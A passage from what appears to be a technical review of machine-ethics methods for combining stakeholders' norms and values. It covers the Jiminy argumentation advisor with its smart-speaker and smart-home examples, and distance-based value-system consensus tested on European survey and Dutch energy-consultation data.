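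Accuracy also stayed above 90 percent when the researchers gave each training case a 40 percent chance of having its verdict replaced at random. The algorithm might therefore be able to use disputed cases, which GenEth leaves out because it can't learn from inconsistent verdicts until somebody removes the inconsistencies, but it would tend to learn the majority's view. Random errors tend to cancel out, while a minority with different values departs from the majority in the same direction every time.

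In *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019) doubt that adjustable weights are enough. They imagine a hospital robot with just enough power to resuscitate the patient in front of it. If more emergencies are likely later, leaving to recharge may have the higher expected value. They argue that the robot should save the patient anyway, partly because nobody would trust a robot that left. They propose ranked principles that rule out some actions even when those actions have the highest expected value.

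Other researchers add reasons to reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to maximise a reward. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) point out that the only justification such an agent can offer is that it maximised its reward. They also distinguish doing the right thing from responding to the right reason. For example, someone who donates to Doctors Without Borders because most doctors have brown eyes does the right thing, but not for the right reason.

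*Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) describes an agent that works out its obligations from explicit reasons before it acts. In one example, it has a reason to wait in front of a bridge and a reason to rescue a drowning person, and it can't do both. Until it has learned which reason takes priority, it chooses at random. A "moral judge" who disagrees with the choice sends feedback that the agent can use to improve its theory of reasons. If two judges ranked the reasons differently, the agent would receive contradictory feedback, and someone would have to decide which judge to follow.

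## Norms from a maker, a user and the law: the Jiminy advisor

GenEth trains only on cases that ethicists agree about, so it offers little help when a device's maker, its owner and the state disagree about what the device should do. Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023), in *The Jiminy Advisor*, designed a program for this situation. Jiminy stores a separate set of norms for each stakeholder. When the device faces a morally sensitive choice, Jiminy builds arguments from these norms, works out which arguments can be accepted together, and recommends what the device should do. The stakeholders write their norms in advance because they can't be consulted about every choice. The paper presents a formal design with worked examples but no experiments.

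### Three kinds of norm

Unlike the Andersons' duties, which bear on every case, a norm applies only when its conditions hold. Jiminy uses three kinds:

- A regulative norm states an obligation: "a device that finds a threat should report it."
- A permissive norm states an exception to an obligation. A therapist must keep a client's secrets, but may break confidentiality if the client threatens someone.
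- A constitutive norm states what counts as what. A signature counts as a contract when it is on a document that sets out terms, but not when it is on a blank sheet.

A stakeholder's set of norms is called a normative system. In the paper's main example, a smart speaker picks up information about a danger that could kill many people. Four facts are known: the manufacturer made the speaker, the speaker collects user data, the data indicate a threat, and the manufacturer is registered in Norway. The stakeholders supply six norms.

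| Stakeholder | If | Then | Short name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | The manufacturer made the speaker | It should comply with the law | Law |
| Law | The manufacturer does business legally in Norway | It should comply with the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation | GDPR |
| User | The speaker collects user data | It should protect users' privacy | Privacy |
| User | The speaker finds a threat | It should report the threat to the authorities | Report |
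| Manufacturer | The speaker finds a threat | It should collect data without users' explicit permission | Collect |
| Manufacturer | The manufacturer is registered in Norway | This counts as doing business legally in Norway | Business |

The last norm is constitutive and the others are regulative.

### Arguments, attacks and extensions

Jiminy uses formal argumentation, a branch of logic that builds largely on a 1995 paper by Phan Minh Dung. An argument here is a chain of norms that starts from the facts, such as "the speaker has found a threat, so it should report it". One argument attacks another if its conclusion conflicts with the other's conclusion or with a step leading to it. All the stakeholders share one list of conflicts:

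- Privacy and Law attack each other.
- Privacy and Collect attack each other.
- GDPR and Collect attack each other.
- Collect attacks Law, but Law does not attack Collect.
- Privacy attacks Report, but Report does not attack Privacy.

Some attacks fail because the attacking argument has lower priority than its target. Facts and constitutive norms take priority over obligations, since otherwise a claim about how things ought to be could override a description of how they are. Permissive norms also take priority over obligations, because their purpose is to make exceptions. Two obligations have equal priority unless a further rule ranks them.

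An extension is a set of arguments that do not attack one another and that counterattack every outside attacker. It is preferred if no larger set containing it is also an extension. In the user's norms, for example, Privacy attacks Report, which does not attack back, so the user's only preferred extension contains Privacy but not Report.

### Moral dilemmas and normative conflicts

Suppose a smart speaker overhears a religious remark in a country where blasphemy is a crime. One stakeholder wants it to alert the police and another wants it to alert the parents. Liao and colleagues call this a moral dilemma, because the two obligations conflict. A normative conflict is a disagreement about the nature of the situation, such as whether the remark counts as blasphemy. It can cause a dilemma, since only the stakeholder who considers the remark blasphemous might conclude that the speaker should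 call the police.

With norms, the stakeholders can see which step they disagree about. One of them might reply that the voices belong to children, that the remark isn't blasphemous, or that the household's privacy matters more than reporting blasphemy, and each reply calls for a different discussion.

Jiminy looks for dilemmas and settles normative conflicts only as part of that process, so stakeholders who classify a remark differently but want the same action can continue to disagree. However, the speaker example leaves out its most important normative conflict, which is over whether something is legally a threat. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that this is open to debate but treat it as a fact to keep the example short. In a real home, people would probably argue about this more than anything else.

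### Three attempts to resolve the dilemma

Jiminy first evaluates each stakeholder's norms separately. The law's norms support Law, the manufacturer's support Collect and the user's support Privacy. Every pair of these conflicts, so Jiminy tries three methods in turn. The table shows which sets of obligations are acceptable at each stage.

| Stage | Acceptable sets of obligations |
|---|---|
| Each stakeholder separately | Law; Collect; Privacy |
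| All arguments in one graph | Collect and Report; Privacy |
| Norms combined | Law, GDPR and Report; Collect and Report; GDPR and Privacy |
| Priority rules added | Law, GDPR and Report |

The first method puts everyone's arguments into one graph, where they can attack each other. Collect now attacks Law. Only Privacy could defend Law by attacking Collect, but Privacy also conflicts with Law, so Law can no longer be accepted. Report becomes acceptable again because Collect attacks Privacy, the only argument against reporting. The speaker must still choose whether to collect and report or to protect privacy.

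The second method combines the norms themselves, so one argument can use norms from several stakeholders. The law requires businesses in Norway to follow the GDPR but has no norm for what counts as a business. The manufacturer's constitutive norm fills that gap, so the GDPR argument can be built for the first time. It attacks Collect, which reinstates Law. There are now three acceptable sets instead of two, so combining the norms has made the dilemma worse.

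It can also help, as when Liao and colleagues replace the GDPR norm with a permission for businesses in Norway not to protect privacy. The manufacturer's norm activates this permission, which defeats Privacy, leaving only the recommendation to comply with the law and report the threat. In their version the permission also defeats Collect, though it is less clear why it should. If it did not, the speaker would collect data without permission.

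The last resort is a set of rules on whose norms prevail in the current context:

- If the speaker collects user data, the law outranks the manufacturer.
- If it has found a threat, the law outranks the user.
- If there is no threat, the user outranks the law.

An attack on a higher-ranked argument now fails, and the higher-ranked argument defeats its attacker. Law therefore defeats both Collect and Privacy, and no remaining argument defeats Report. Jiminy recommends complying with the law and the GDPR and reporting the threat, but not protecting the user's privacy and not collecting data without permission.

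Stakeholders might try to trigger a priority rule in their own favour. For example, if the law takes priority in life-threatening situations, its representatives have a reason to classify many situations as life-threatening. Jiminy guards against this by letting a classification give a stakeholder priority only if it holds up against the other stakeholders' arguments.

No stakeholder would have reached this recommendation alone. The user's norms put privacy above reporting, and the law has no norm about reporting threats. The advisor recommends reporting the threat because the law's general requirement of compliance defeats the user's privacy objection to the user's own reporting norm. People who want stakeholders to learn from each other's reasons may welcome this result, but a user who had already decided that privacy should take priority may not.

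### Who writes the rules

Liao and colleagues take the priority rules as given and say that their source depends on the field of use. The stakeholders do not write these rules as part of their own norms, and the same seems true of the shared list of conflicts. Small changes to either the rules or the list reverse the recommendation.

| Change | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| None | Law, GDPR and Report |
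| The user outranks the law when there is a threat | GDPR and Privacy |
| Law and Privacy no longer attack each other | Law, GDPR and Privacy |

After either change, the speaker protects the user's privacy and doesn't report the threat. The second change seems reasonable, since the GDPR is a privacy law. Liao and colleagues say only that the conflicts follow from what the obligations mean.

Wu and Bodhwani write about language models, but their advice also applies here. They think high-stakes rules for combining views may need public participation or the backing of an institution. They also want designers to report who set any limits on the views a system supports and whether those limits suppress some groups more than others.

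The priority rules are at least visible. Jiminy can explain that it recommends reporting because Privacy was the only objection, Law defeats Privacy, and the law outranks the user when there is a threat. A user who dislikes the result then knows which rule to challenge. Liao and colleagues also suggest that stakeholders in sensitive applications could accept the recommendation from the first stage that leaves no dilemma, so that the priority rules are used only when strictly necessary.

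### The earlier version: a fixed order of values

*Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2019) used the same order of values in every situation. In its example, a smart home detects a teenager smoking marijuana where possession is illegal. The home can alert the parents, alert both the parents and the police, or do nothing. Each argument about whether to alert the police comes with the values behind its norms.

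| Stakeholder | Argument | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Family | Smoking marijuana is bad behaviour, which the parents should deal with, so don't alert the police | Health, responsibility, autonomy |
| Manufacturer | We should do good to our customers, so don't report them to the police | Good to consumers, privacy |
| Law | A minor smoking marijuana is illegal, so alert the police | Health, legality |

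The teenager could argue that medical use is not illegal, but the home has detected that the smoking is recreational. This leaves two preferred extensions, one for alerting the police and one against. To choose between them, the home compares the values in each, using this order: legality, responsibility, privacy, autonomy, good to consumers, health.

There are two ways to extend an order of single values to sets of values. Under the "democratic" principle, which has nothing to do with voting, one set is at least as good as another if, for every value in the second set, the first contains one at least as important. Legality is at the top of the order, so under this principle the home should alert the police. Under the "elitist" principle, the first set is at least as good if the second contains some value that every value in the first matches or exceeds in importance. Both sets contain health,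 the least important value, so they tie.

With a complete order like this one, the democratic principle compares only the most important value in each set, and the elitist principle compares only the least important. The result can therefore depend on the value used to label an objection. For example, if the family had objected to marijuana as irresponsible rather than unhealthy, its side would no longer include health, and the elitist principle would favour not alerting the police.

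The 2019 design adapts Trevor Bench-Capon's value-based argumentation, in which each argument promotes a value and each audience has its own ranking of values. An attack fails if the audience ranks the value of the attacked argument above the attacker's. Suppose the argument for alerting the police promotes legality and the argument against promotes autonomy. An audience will accept whichever argument promotes the value it ranks higher. This shows which conclusions depend on an audience's ranking, but not whose ranking a shared device should use. The 2019 design uses a single order for all stakeholders, which it applies only after finding the extensions.

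The designers already saw the choice of order as an open problem. They suggested that certification authorities might set the order, or that users might set their own when the device can do little harm. By 2023 they had given up a global order of values or stakeholders, because the stakeholders may not agree on one. They compare stakeholders to countries in international law, where no country ranks above the others but special rules can decide whose law governs a particular inheritance or contract. Rules that depend on context also seem more sensible in practice. The 2023 rules let the user prevail over the law unless there is a serious threat, whereas an order with legality at the top treats a teenager's joint and a planned massacre alike.

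### Arguments against majority voting

Liao and colleagues reject majority voting but argue against it only briefly. They think a "yes" or "no" from each stakeholder is not enough, because stakeholders may follow different ethical theories or none at all. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, gives a better reason. When stakeholders judge a case separately and then vote, one with a very relevant argument can't share it with the others, whose minds it might have changed.

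The speaker example supports this. A vote on the stakeholders' separate conclusions would end in a three-way tie between Law, Collect and Privacy. Reporting the threat and complying with the GDPR would not be among the options, because those conclusions survive only when the stakeholders' norms interact. A vote would also require someone to decide how many votes a legal code should have.

People who deliberate before they vote can change their minds, but the norms stored in Jiminy stay the same however good the opposing argument is. Jiminy's first two methods also ignore how many stakeholders submit a norm, so if a hundred more users submitted the same privacy norm, the acceptable sets would not change. This stops a manufacturer from gaining influence by entering its subsidiaries as separate stakeholders, but it also lets one stakeholder's norm block a norm that nearly everyone else supports.

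*Dialogues on moral theories* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2018) combines argument with aggregation differently. Agents take turns proposing complete sets of rules for their society. Each set has a utility for every agent, which might depend on the rules that support the set's accepted conclusions. The group can then apply the sum rule or maximin, or look for a set where no change would make one agent better off without making another worse off. This takes everyone's interests into account, but the sum rule and maximin need utilities that are comparable across agents, and it is unclear what such a utility would mean for a legal code.

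### The cost of computing extensions

Jiminy's running example uses preferred extensions, which are hard to compute. According to *Computing Repairs Under Functional and Inclusion Dependencies via Argumentation* (2023), deciding whether a graph has a non-empty preferred extension is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Checking whether an argument belongs to every preferred extension is harder, because ruling this out requires finding an extension without the argument and showing that it can't be enlarged. *Complexity of Grounded Semantics and Preferred Semantics in Finitary Argumentation Frameworks* (2026) finds a jump in difficulty at the same question for certain infinite graphs.

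The number of extensions can also grow very quickly. Twenty separate pairs of mutually attacking arguments produce over a million preferred extensions, because either argument in each pair can be accepted. Liao and colleagues warn that the number of candidates grows exponentially from one stage to the next. For urgent decisions, such as those of a self-driving car, they suggest running as many stages as time allows and using the latest result.

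That works only if later results are better, and in the speaker example the intermediate results are of little use. After the first method the speaker has two options, neither of which includes complying with the law, and after the second it has three. A device that ran out of time after either method would still have to choose between the options itself.

The grounded extension is much faster to compute. It starts with the arguments that nothing attacks, adds those they defend, and continues until there is nothing to add. Every graph has exactly one. However, Liao and colleagues note that it often leads to an empty recommendation. In the speaker example, it contains no obligations after the first or second method, because every obligation is attacked and the unattacked arguments don't defend it. Once the priority rules apply, it gives the same recommendation as the preferred extension. A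 designer who expects to need the priority rules could therefore use the grounded extension.

### Unforeseen situations and reluctant stakeholders

Jiminy treats a situation as morally sensitive only if the facts match the conditions of some norm. Otherwise the device follows its ordinary programming. A danger that no stakeholder thought of therefore produces no warning. Liao and colleagues accept this limit and point out that legislators cannot predict every danger either. Stakeholders can add norms later, just as legislators can add laws.

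If designers must identify the sensitive situations in advance, they could also settle each one in advance and do without Jiminy. Liao and colleagues reply in an extended abstract of the same paper that stakeholders may change during a device's lifetime. With separate normative systems, a designer can add or remove a stakeholder and see who supported each decision. This seems a good reason to keep the norms separate, though a designer could still compute the answers to common cases beforehand. The abstract also mentions default actions for dilemmas that none of the three methods resolves.

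Alcaraz raises further practical objections. Someone must write all the rules that generate arguments and attacks, and Jiminy chooses actions in advance without allowing for uncertainty about their effects. Stakeholders may also be reluctant to reveal what they know. A manufacturer might not want to disclose its agreements with other companies, and its own statements can be used against it. In the speaker example, the GDPR argument depends on the manufacturer's statement that it counts as a business in Norway. Without that statement, Jiminy would still have recommended complying with the law and reporting the threat, but the specific obligation to follow the GDPR would have disappeared.

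Alcaraz's system changes several parts of the design. It judges what an agent has done, counts any violations, and trains the agent to avoid them. The stakeholders' arguments determine whether each norm applies. In one example, a norm forbids stopping on the road. The taxi company's model makes an exception for taxis while they are in service. The police's model removes that exception if there is a parking space nearby or the road is fast.

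The system normally uses the grounded extension. If two arguments attack each other and leave the norm undecided, a fixed order of stakeholders can break the tie. This restores part of what Liao and colleagues had given up, but makes the result easier to compute. If the norm is still undecided, the system treats it as not applying, so the disagreement leaves the agent free to act. This default is dangerous for norms that protect people from harm, though it may be acceptable for a short stop at the roadside. Alcaraz also developed an algorithm that learns exceptions from data, to reduce the work of writing them by hand.

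### Merging norms before a dispute arises

Another approach is to rewrite the stakeholders' rules in advance so that they no longer clash. Ozaki, Rehman and colleagues (2022) do this in *Finding Common Ground for Incoherent Horn Expressions* by treating specific rules as exceptions to general ones. Suppose one stakeholder wants a robot to call the police about any illegal activity, and another wants it to call the parents if a child is responsible. Everyone agrees that the robot should not do both. The algorithm keeps the rule about children and narrows the general rule to offenders who are not children.

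The merged rules must meet six requirements, given here in outline. They must be coherent, and they must include all the original rules if those were already coherent. They must not directly oppose any stakeholder's rule. Every merged rule must come from some stakeholder's rule, and every original rule must be kept in at least a weaker form. The algorithm must also not add irrelevant conditions to a rule, for example by having the police called only when the robot's battery is low.

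The algorithm runs in polynomial time, but it requires that the rules not be circular or redundant and that any conflict between them can be resolved by adding an exception. If one stakeholder wants to call the police about any illegal activity and another wants to call the parents instead, neither rule is more specific, so there is no exception to add. Ozaki and colleagues take this as a sign that the stakeholders need to think further about their rules. They also assume that every general rule is meant to allow exceptions, so a stakeholder who meant a rule to hold without exception would still have it overridden by someone else's narrower, conflicting rule.

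George and Ozaki (2025), in *On Middle Grounds for Preference Statements*, extend the idea to other kinds of statement, including preferences like those in the Moral Machine. Suppose one person would rather save one adult and four children than two adults, three children and three dogs, and another prefers the opposite. A possible middle ground is that saving the first group is at least as good as saving two adults and three children without the dogs. Neither person has to reject this, but it doesn't settle which of the original groups to save. George and Ozaki prove that preferences may have no middle ground or more than one. They accept that a middle ground can be too weak to decide a case, but value it for preserving something all the stakeholders can agree on, which a vote may not do.

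Rewriting also makes rules harder to update. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (2024) warns that long chains of edits are difficult to maintain. Its calculus instead leaves the norms intact and determines which one prevails when they conflict, but the order in which an agent states its norms matters. With several stakeholders, this would raise a fairness problem that the 2019 Jiminy paper mentions, because whoever submits norms last can take advantage of knowing everyone else's.

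*Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (2025) aims to keep the most important and relevant norms and to change or remove others. It also aims to retain directly conflicting norms, where ordinary argumentation would accept only one.

*Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs* (2026) warns that pooling several normative systems can create conflicts, and it uses the agent's role to resolve them. Each role has its own balance of values, which influences which norm prevails. An agent with several roles needs a further policy for combining these balances. Values thus help settle conflicts between norms, as in the 2019 smart home, but their importance can vary with the role.

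## Value systems as tables of numbers: the European Values Study

The 2019 smart home attached values to arguments as labels and used one ranking of values for everybody. A label can't record how strongly an action serves a value, or that two people disagree about whether it serves the value at all. In *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022) record both by giving each stakeholder two tables of numbers. They then look for the pair of tables closest to everyone's.

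### Two tables per stakeholder

The judgement table has a row for each value and a column for each action. Each cell contains a number from −1 to 1 that measures how far the action promotes or demotes the value. The priority table compares the values in pairs, with 0.5 meaning indifference. A 0.75 for environmental protection over economic development means a fairly clear preference for environmental protection.

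Lera-Leri and colleagues use dress at a funeral as an example. Two people may both rank respect first, but one grew up where mourners wear black and the other where they wear white, so their priority tables match but their judgement tables differ. Another two might agree that black is respectful but disagree about whether respect matters more than comfort. A vote on what to wear could split the same way in both cases, although the first pair need to discuss what respect requires and the second pair need to discuss how much it matters.

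In *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026) give a small example in which four friends choose between a private car and car sharing. The friends rate each option on power (being able to go where they like), tradition and safety, from 1 (worst) to 7 (best), and divide a total weight of 1 among the three values. The last column shows each friend's ratings multiplied by their weights and added up.

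| Friend | Private car (power, tradition, safety) | Car sharing (power, tradition, safety) | Weights | Score for car, sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7, 7, 7 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 7.0, 1.0 |
| 2 | 6, 3, 3 | 2, 5, 5 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 3.6, 4.4 |
| 3 | 2, 1, 3 | 6, 7, 3 | 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 2.1, 5.3 |
| 4 | 1, 1, 1 | 7, 7, 7 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 1.0, 7.0 |

A vote would favor car sharing three to one. The tables also show that friends 2 and 3 agree about how safe the car is but give safety very different weights, while friends 1 and 4 disagree about whether it is safe at all. The tables don't show the reasons behind the ratings. Friend 2 rates the car low on safety because he thinks he drives badly, so he might rate it higher if someone else drove.

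### Minimising distance

To combine the tables, Lera-Leri and colleagues choose the consensus numbers that make this distance as small as possible:

( Σ wᵢ |xᵢ − s|ᵖ )^(1/p)

Here xᵢ is stakeholder i's number in a cell, s is the consensus number for that cell, wᵢ is the stakeholder's influence, and the sum runs over all stakeholders and cells. The designer chooses p, which must be at least 1. A higher p makes large gaps count for more. At p = 10, a gap of 4 contributes about a thousand times as much as a gap of 2, and at p = ∞ only the largest gap counts.

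The friends rate the private car's safety at 7, 3, 3 and 1. The table compares three possible consensus ratings.

| Consensus | Sum of gaps (p = 1) | Sum of squared gaps (p = 2) | Largest gap (p = ∞) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | **6** | 20 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 7 | **19** | 3.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 20 | **3** |

At p = 1 the best consensus is the median, 3. Raising it would move it closer to one friend and further from the other three. At p = 2 it is the average, 3.5, and at p = ∞ it is 4, halfway between the two extremes.

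Averaging the ratings gives the car 4, 3 and 3.5, and car sharing 4, 5 and 4. With the averaged weights, car sharing wins by 4.3 to 3.5. At p = ∞ every cell is 4, so the options tie. Friends 1 and 4 hold the two extreme ratings in every cell, so no ratings from friends 2 and 3 could change the result. At p = 1 either option can win, depending on which numbers the software picks. With four people, any number between the two middle ratings is equally close to the group's ratings, and the two middle ratings differ in five of the six cells.

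All of this assumes that the friends use the 1 to 7 scale the same way. If friend 1 tends to pick extreme numbers, so that his 7 and 1 mean what the others mean by 5 and 3, the tie at p = ∞ becomes a win for car sharing.

### Closeness and welfare

Lera-Leri and colleagues call p = 1 utilitarian and p = ∞ egalitarian. They take this reading from Jacinto González-Pachón and Carlos Romero, who use the same distance formula in *Bentham, Marx and Rawls ethical principles* (2016) to derive principles they associate with the three thinkers in the title. The labels fit only if each person is better off when the consensus is closer to their own table.

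That assumption is common in this field. *Egalitarian Judgment Aggregation* (Botan, de Haan and colleagues, 2021) adopts it for groups that answer a series of yes-or-no questions, and counts a person's dissatisfaction as the number of the group's answers that differ from theirs. The assumption makes some sense for people who mainly want the group to respect their moral views.

How closely a decision matches a person's table looks like a weak measure of their welfare, though, because the tables record what people think is right. Someone may lose a great deal from a decision that matches their table perfectly. *Finding Our Moral Values* (Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso, 2025) recommends p = ∞ for decisions that matter greatly to a few people, such as replacing stairs with ramps. But p = ∞ protects people with unusual tables, so someone with extreme opinions who doesn't need a ramp gets a lot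 of extra protection, and a wheelchair user who fills in the same numbers as everybody else gets none.

Even if closeness does measure welfare, "utilitarian" need not mean p = 1. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues let utility fall with the square of the distance, and maximising the sum of those utilities gives a weighted average instead of a median. The choice between the median and the average therefore depends on whether being two points away is twice or four times as bad as being one point away, and the tables contain no evidence about that.

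"Egalitarian" is ambiguous too. Botan and colleagues compare maximin with a requirement that everyone be about equally satisfied. In one two-person case, the first outcome differs from one person's answers on 1 question and from the other's on 3, while the second outcome differs from each person's answers on 4. Maximin selects the first outcome, and the equality requirement selects the second, although both people like it less. Botan and colleagues suggest that the second could still suit a kindergarten teacher who wants to avoid envy over toys, and they prove that no rule can always meet both requirements.

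The p = ∞ rule depends only on the largest gap in any single cell. Someone who is 3 points from the consensus in one cell therefore determines the result ahead of someone who is 2 points away in all six, even though the second person disagrees with far more of the consensus.

Averaging gives people a reason to exaggerate here, as it did with the Moral Machine weights. Botan and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no judgments, no rule immune to manipulation can satisfy either of their egalitarian requirements.

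### When everyone agrees and the consensus differs

Because the method aggregates the two tables separately, the consensus can lead to a recommendation that every stakeholder rejects. In this invented example, Ana and Ben both prefer the private car.

| | Weights (power, safety) | Private car | Car sharing | Score for car, sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.9, 0.1 | 7, 1 | 5, 5 | 6.4, 5 |
| Ben | 0.1, 0.9 | 1, 7 | 5, 5 | 6.4, 5 |
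| Average of the tables | 0.5, 0.5 | 4, 4 | 5, 5 | 4, 5 |

Ana wants power, Ben wants safety, and each thinks the car provides what they want. The averaged tables describe someone who wants both and thinks the car is mediocre at both. The method therefore recommends car sharing, which violates the Pareto condition because Ana and Ben both prefer the car.

A defender could compare Ana and Ben to the two duellists who each overestimate their chances. The safety of a car is largely a matter of fact, so at least one of them is wrong, and pooling their estimates may well be wiser than following either. That defence doesn't work when the ratings are interpretations, as with wearing black or white at a funeral, because neither person is mistaken.

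Abia Alonso and colleagues acknowledge that a consensus value system does not guarantee consensus decisions. They propose measuring the distance between two value systems by how much the resulting decisions differ, a principle they call minimal decision divergence. They have not yet built such a method, and it would have to be tailored to each kind of decision. In Ana and Ben's case, it should result in the private car, since both of their value systems lead to that choice.

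### The European results

Lera-Leri and colleagues illustrate their method with the European Values Study, a large survey of attitudes. The stakeholders are 34 countries, the values are religiosity and permissiveness, and the actions are parenthood by same-sex couples and divorce. A country's priority for religiosity is the share of its respondents who consider religion important in their lives, from 0.22 in Czechia to 0.94 in Georgia. The opinions of religious respondents fill the religiosity row of the judgement table, and everyone else's opinions fill the permissiveness row.

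The survey answers fit this format only loosely. Religious Swedes are fairly tolerant of divorce, at 0.56, and the table records this as a judgment that divorce promotes religiosity, although respondents weren't asked about that and few people would say it. A country split evenly between believers and non-believers also gets the same priority, 0.5, as a country where everyone is indifferent. Lera-Leri and colleagues say they aim to show how the method works, not to describe European values realistically.

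The following results come from a longer journal version, *Aggregating value systems for decision support* (Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues, 2024). A priority above 0.5 means that religiosity ranks first.

| Countries' influence | p | Priority of religiosity | Same-sex parents, religiosity row | Same-sex parents, permissiveness row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 0.504 | −0.288 | −0.054 |
| Equal | 2 | 0.535 | −0.224 | −0.032 |
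| By population | 1 | 0.444 | 0.007 | 0.187 |
| By population | 2 | 0.495 | −0.128 | 0.059 |
| By population | 3 | 0.521 | −0.154 | 0.015 |
| Either | ∞ | 0.580 | −0.148 | −0.077 |

Divorce gets a positive number in every row, but the sign for same-sex parents depends on the settings. With population weights and p = 1, large countries such as Germany, France and Britain determine the result, and the consensus ranks permissiveness first and gives same-sex parents a positive number. Raising p to 3 puts religiosity first. At p = ∞, the number for same-sex parents is negative in both rows, and population no longer matters.

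At p = ∞, the permissiveness figure for same-sex parents depends only on the two countries with the most extreme numbers, Azerbaijan (−0.85) and Iceland (0.70). These countries also set the largest gap in the judgement table, so the other cells can vary without increasing it. For divorce in the permissiveness row, the 2022 paper gives 0.234 and the 2024 version gives 0.159. According to the published country figures, any number between 0 and 0.32 would do equally well.

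The first row of the table has a similar problem. Seventeen countries are above 0.5 on religiosity and seventeen are below, so any number between Lithuania's 0.48 and Russia's 0.51 is an equally good median. Religiosity ranks narrowly first only because the software happened to return the reported value of 0.504.

To help with the choice of p, Lera-Leri and colleagues find the value whose consensus is equally far from the p = 1 and p = ∞ results. It lies between 2 and 3 for the European data and near 3 for another dataset, so the same p can lean towards the majority in one dataset and towards the extremes in another. A policymaker can use this value to see what a given p does, but not to decide which p to choose. *A General Approach for Computing a Consensus in Group Decision Making* (2024) minimises the distances for several values of p at once instead of picking one, though someone would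 presumably still have to decide how much weight to give each.

### A consultation where both extremes fail

The other dataset comes from a 2020 consultation on energy policy in Súdwest-Fryslân, a Dutch municipality. Residents divided 100 points among six policies and explained their choices in writing. From these responses, researchers estimated each person's ranking of five values and a table of ones and zeros showing whether each value was relevant to each policy.

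Lera-Leri and colleagues combined the estimates for 795 people. At p = 2, each cell is the share of people who made the connection. About 45 percent linked leadership to the policy of letting the municipality take charge, and 40 percent linked self-determination to residents generating their own energy. No cell reached 50 percent, so at p = 1 the whole table is zero, as if no value were relevant to any policy. At p = ∞, every cell is 0.5 and all five values tie. Compared with p = 1, the largest gap between any person and the consensus is half as large, but the average gap is about seven times as large.

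Of these three settings, only averaging produces a table the municipality could use. The other two fail partly because relevance is encoded as ones and zeros, which limits the median to 0 or 1 unless a cell is evenly split. If residents had rated relevance from 1 to 7, the median might have preserved more of what they said.

### Several agreements in place of one

A table with 0.5 in every cell matches none of the residents' own tables, so Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues drop the requirement of a single consensus. Each person supplies their tables and two limits, one on how far an agreed judgement table may be from their own and one on how far the agreed weights may be from theirs.

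1. It links any two people whose tables are within both people's limits.
2. Each person's tables move a little towards those of the people they are linked to, with a pull back towards positions that suit that person better.
3. It checks the distances again, adds and removes links, and repeats until the tables stop changing.
4. People who are still connected, directly or through others, form a group with one shared value system.

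Each group's agreement maximises the sum of its members' utilities. A person loses more utility from a change to a value they weight heavily, because the formula divides the gap by one minus that weight before squaring it. If all four friends formed one group, friend 2, with a weight of 0.6 on safety, would have four times as much influence on the car's safety rating as friend 1, with a weight of 0.2. The consensus would be about 3.1 instead of the plain average of 3.5. It is reasonable to make the smallest changes where people care most, but caring about safety doesn't make someone a better judge of which car is safe. Friends could also gain influence by exaggerating how much they care, since one who claimed a weight of 0.9 would have 64 times as much influence as friend 1.

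The limits may protect people less than they seem to. The published formula compares the current tables of linked people with each other, not with the tables they started from. Suppose seven people each rate one item with a different whole number from 1 to 7, and each accepts a distance of 1.5. Each person is within 1.5 points of a neighbour, so all seven can stay linked and end up at 4. The people who started at 1 and 7 would then have moved 3 points, twice the distance they accepted.

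In the experiments, Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues set the limits instead of the participants. They gave each participant the same limits, based on the distances between pairs of participants. The data covered 876 residents from the Dutch consultation and 36 countries from the European survey.

| Limit | Groups of residents | Groups of countries |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of pairs are closer | 45 | 11 |
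| Half of pairs are closer | 8 | 2 |
| Three quarters of pairs are closer | 3 | 1 |
| Largest distance between any pair | 1 | not tested |

Many of the 45 groups contain only one person. When countries are divided into two groups, most of Eastern Europe, along with Italy and Portugal, puts religiosity first, while most of Western Europe puts permissiveness first. One group's shared table shows approval of divorce and same-sex parents in both rows. The other group's table shows approval only of divorce, and only in the permissiveness row. The paper assigns the first table to the religious group, but the country figures from 2022 suggest the labels are swapped.

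Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues report much higher utilities than the single-consensus method achieves. Smaller groups will nearly always score better on this measure, because a person alone in a group keeps their own table and loses nothing. Choosing the number of groups therefore means balancing fidelity against usefulness, and the researchers favour eight for the Dutch data on those grounds.

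### When one decision is still needed

Several agreements are enough if each group can act on its own. Friend 1 can drive while the others share a car. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that the municipality could adopt different energy policies in different areas if like-minded residents live near each other. But a country can't have two adoption laws for the same couple, and a town has only one energy budget.

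Each of the six policies comes first, or ties for first, in at least one of the eight Dutch groups. Becoming an energy supplier for the whole country is the top choice of two groups, yet it received the fewest points in the consultation, averaging under 5 out of 100. Counting each group equally would therefore put a policy with little support in a strong position.

Lera-Leri and colleagues plan to find a consensus within each community and then combine the results. The example of the friends can show what depends on the second step. Suppose each friend accepts any difference in weights and a distance of up to 7 between judgement tables, measured as the square root of the summed squared differences. Friends 2, 3 and 4 then form a group, and friend 1 stays alone. The table uses plain averages within the group.

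| How the two groups count | Private car (power, tradition, safety) | Car sharing (power, tradition, safety) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| By number of members | 4, 3, 3.5 | 4, 5, 4 | Car sharing |
| Equally | 5, 4.3, 4.7 | 3, 3.7, 3 | Private car |

Weighting each group by its size gives the same result as averaging everyone at the start, so the grouping has no effect. Weighting the groups equally lets friend 1 overrule the other three on every value. A compromise between the two is possible, but someone has to choose it, as with p.

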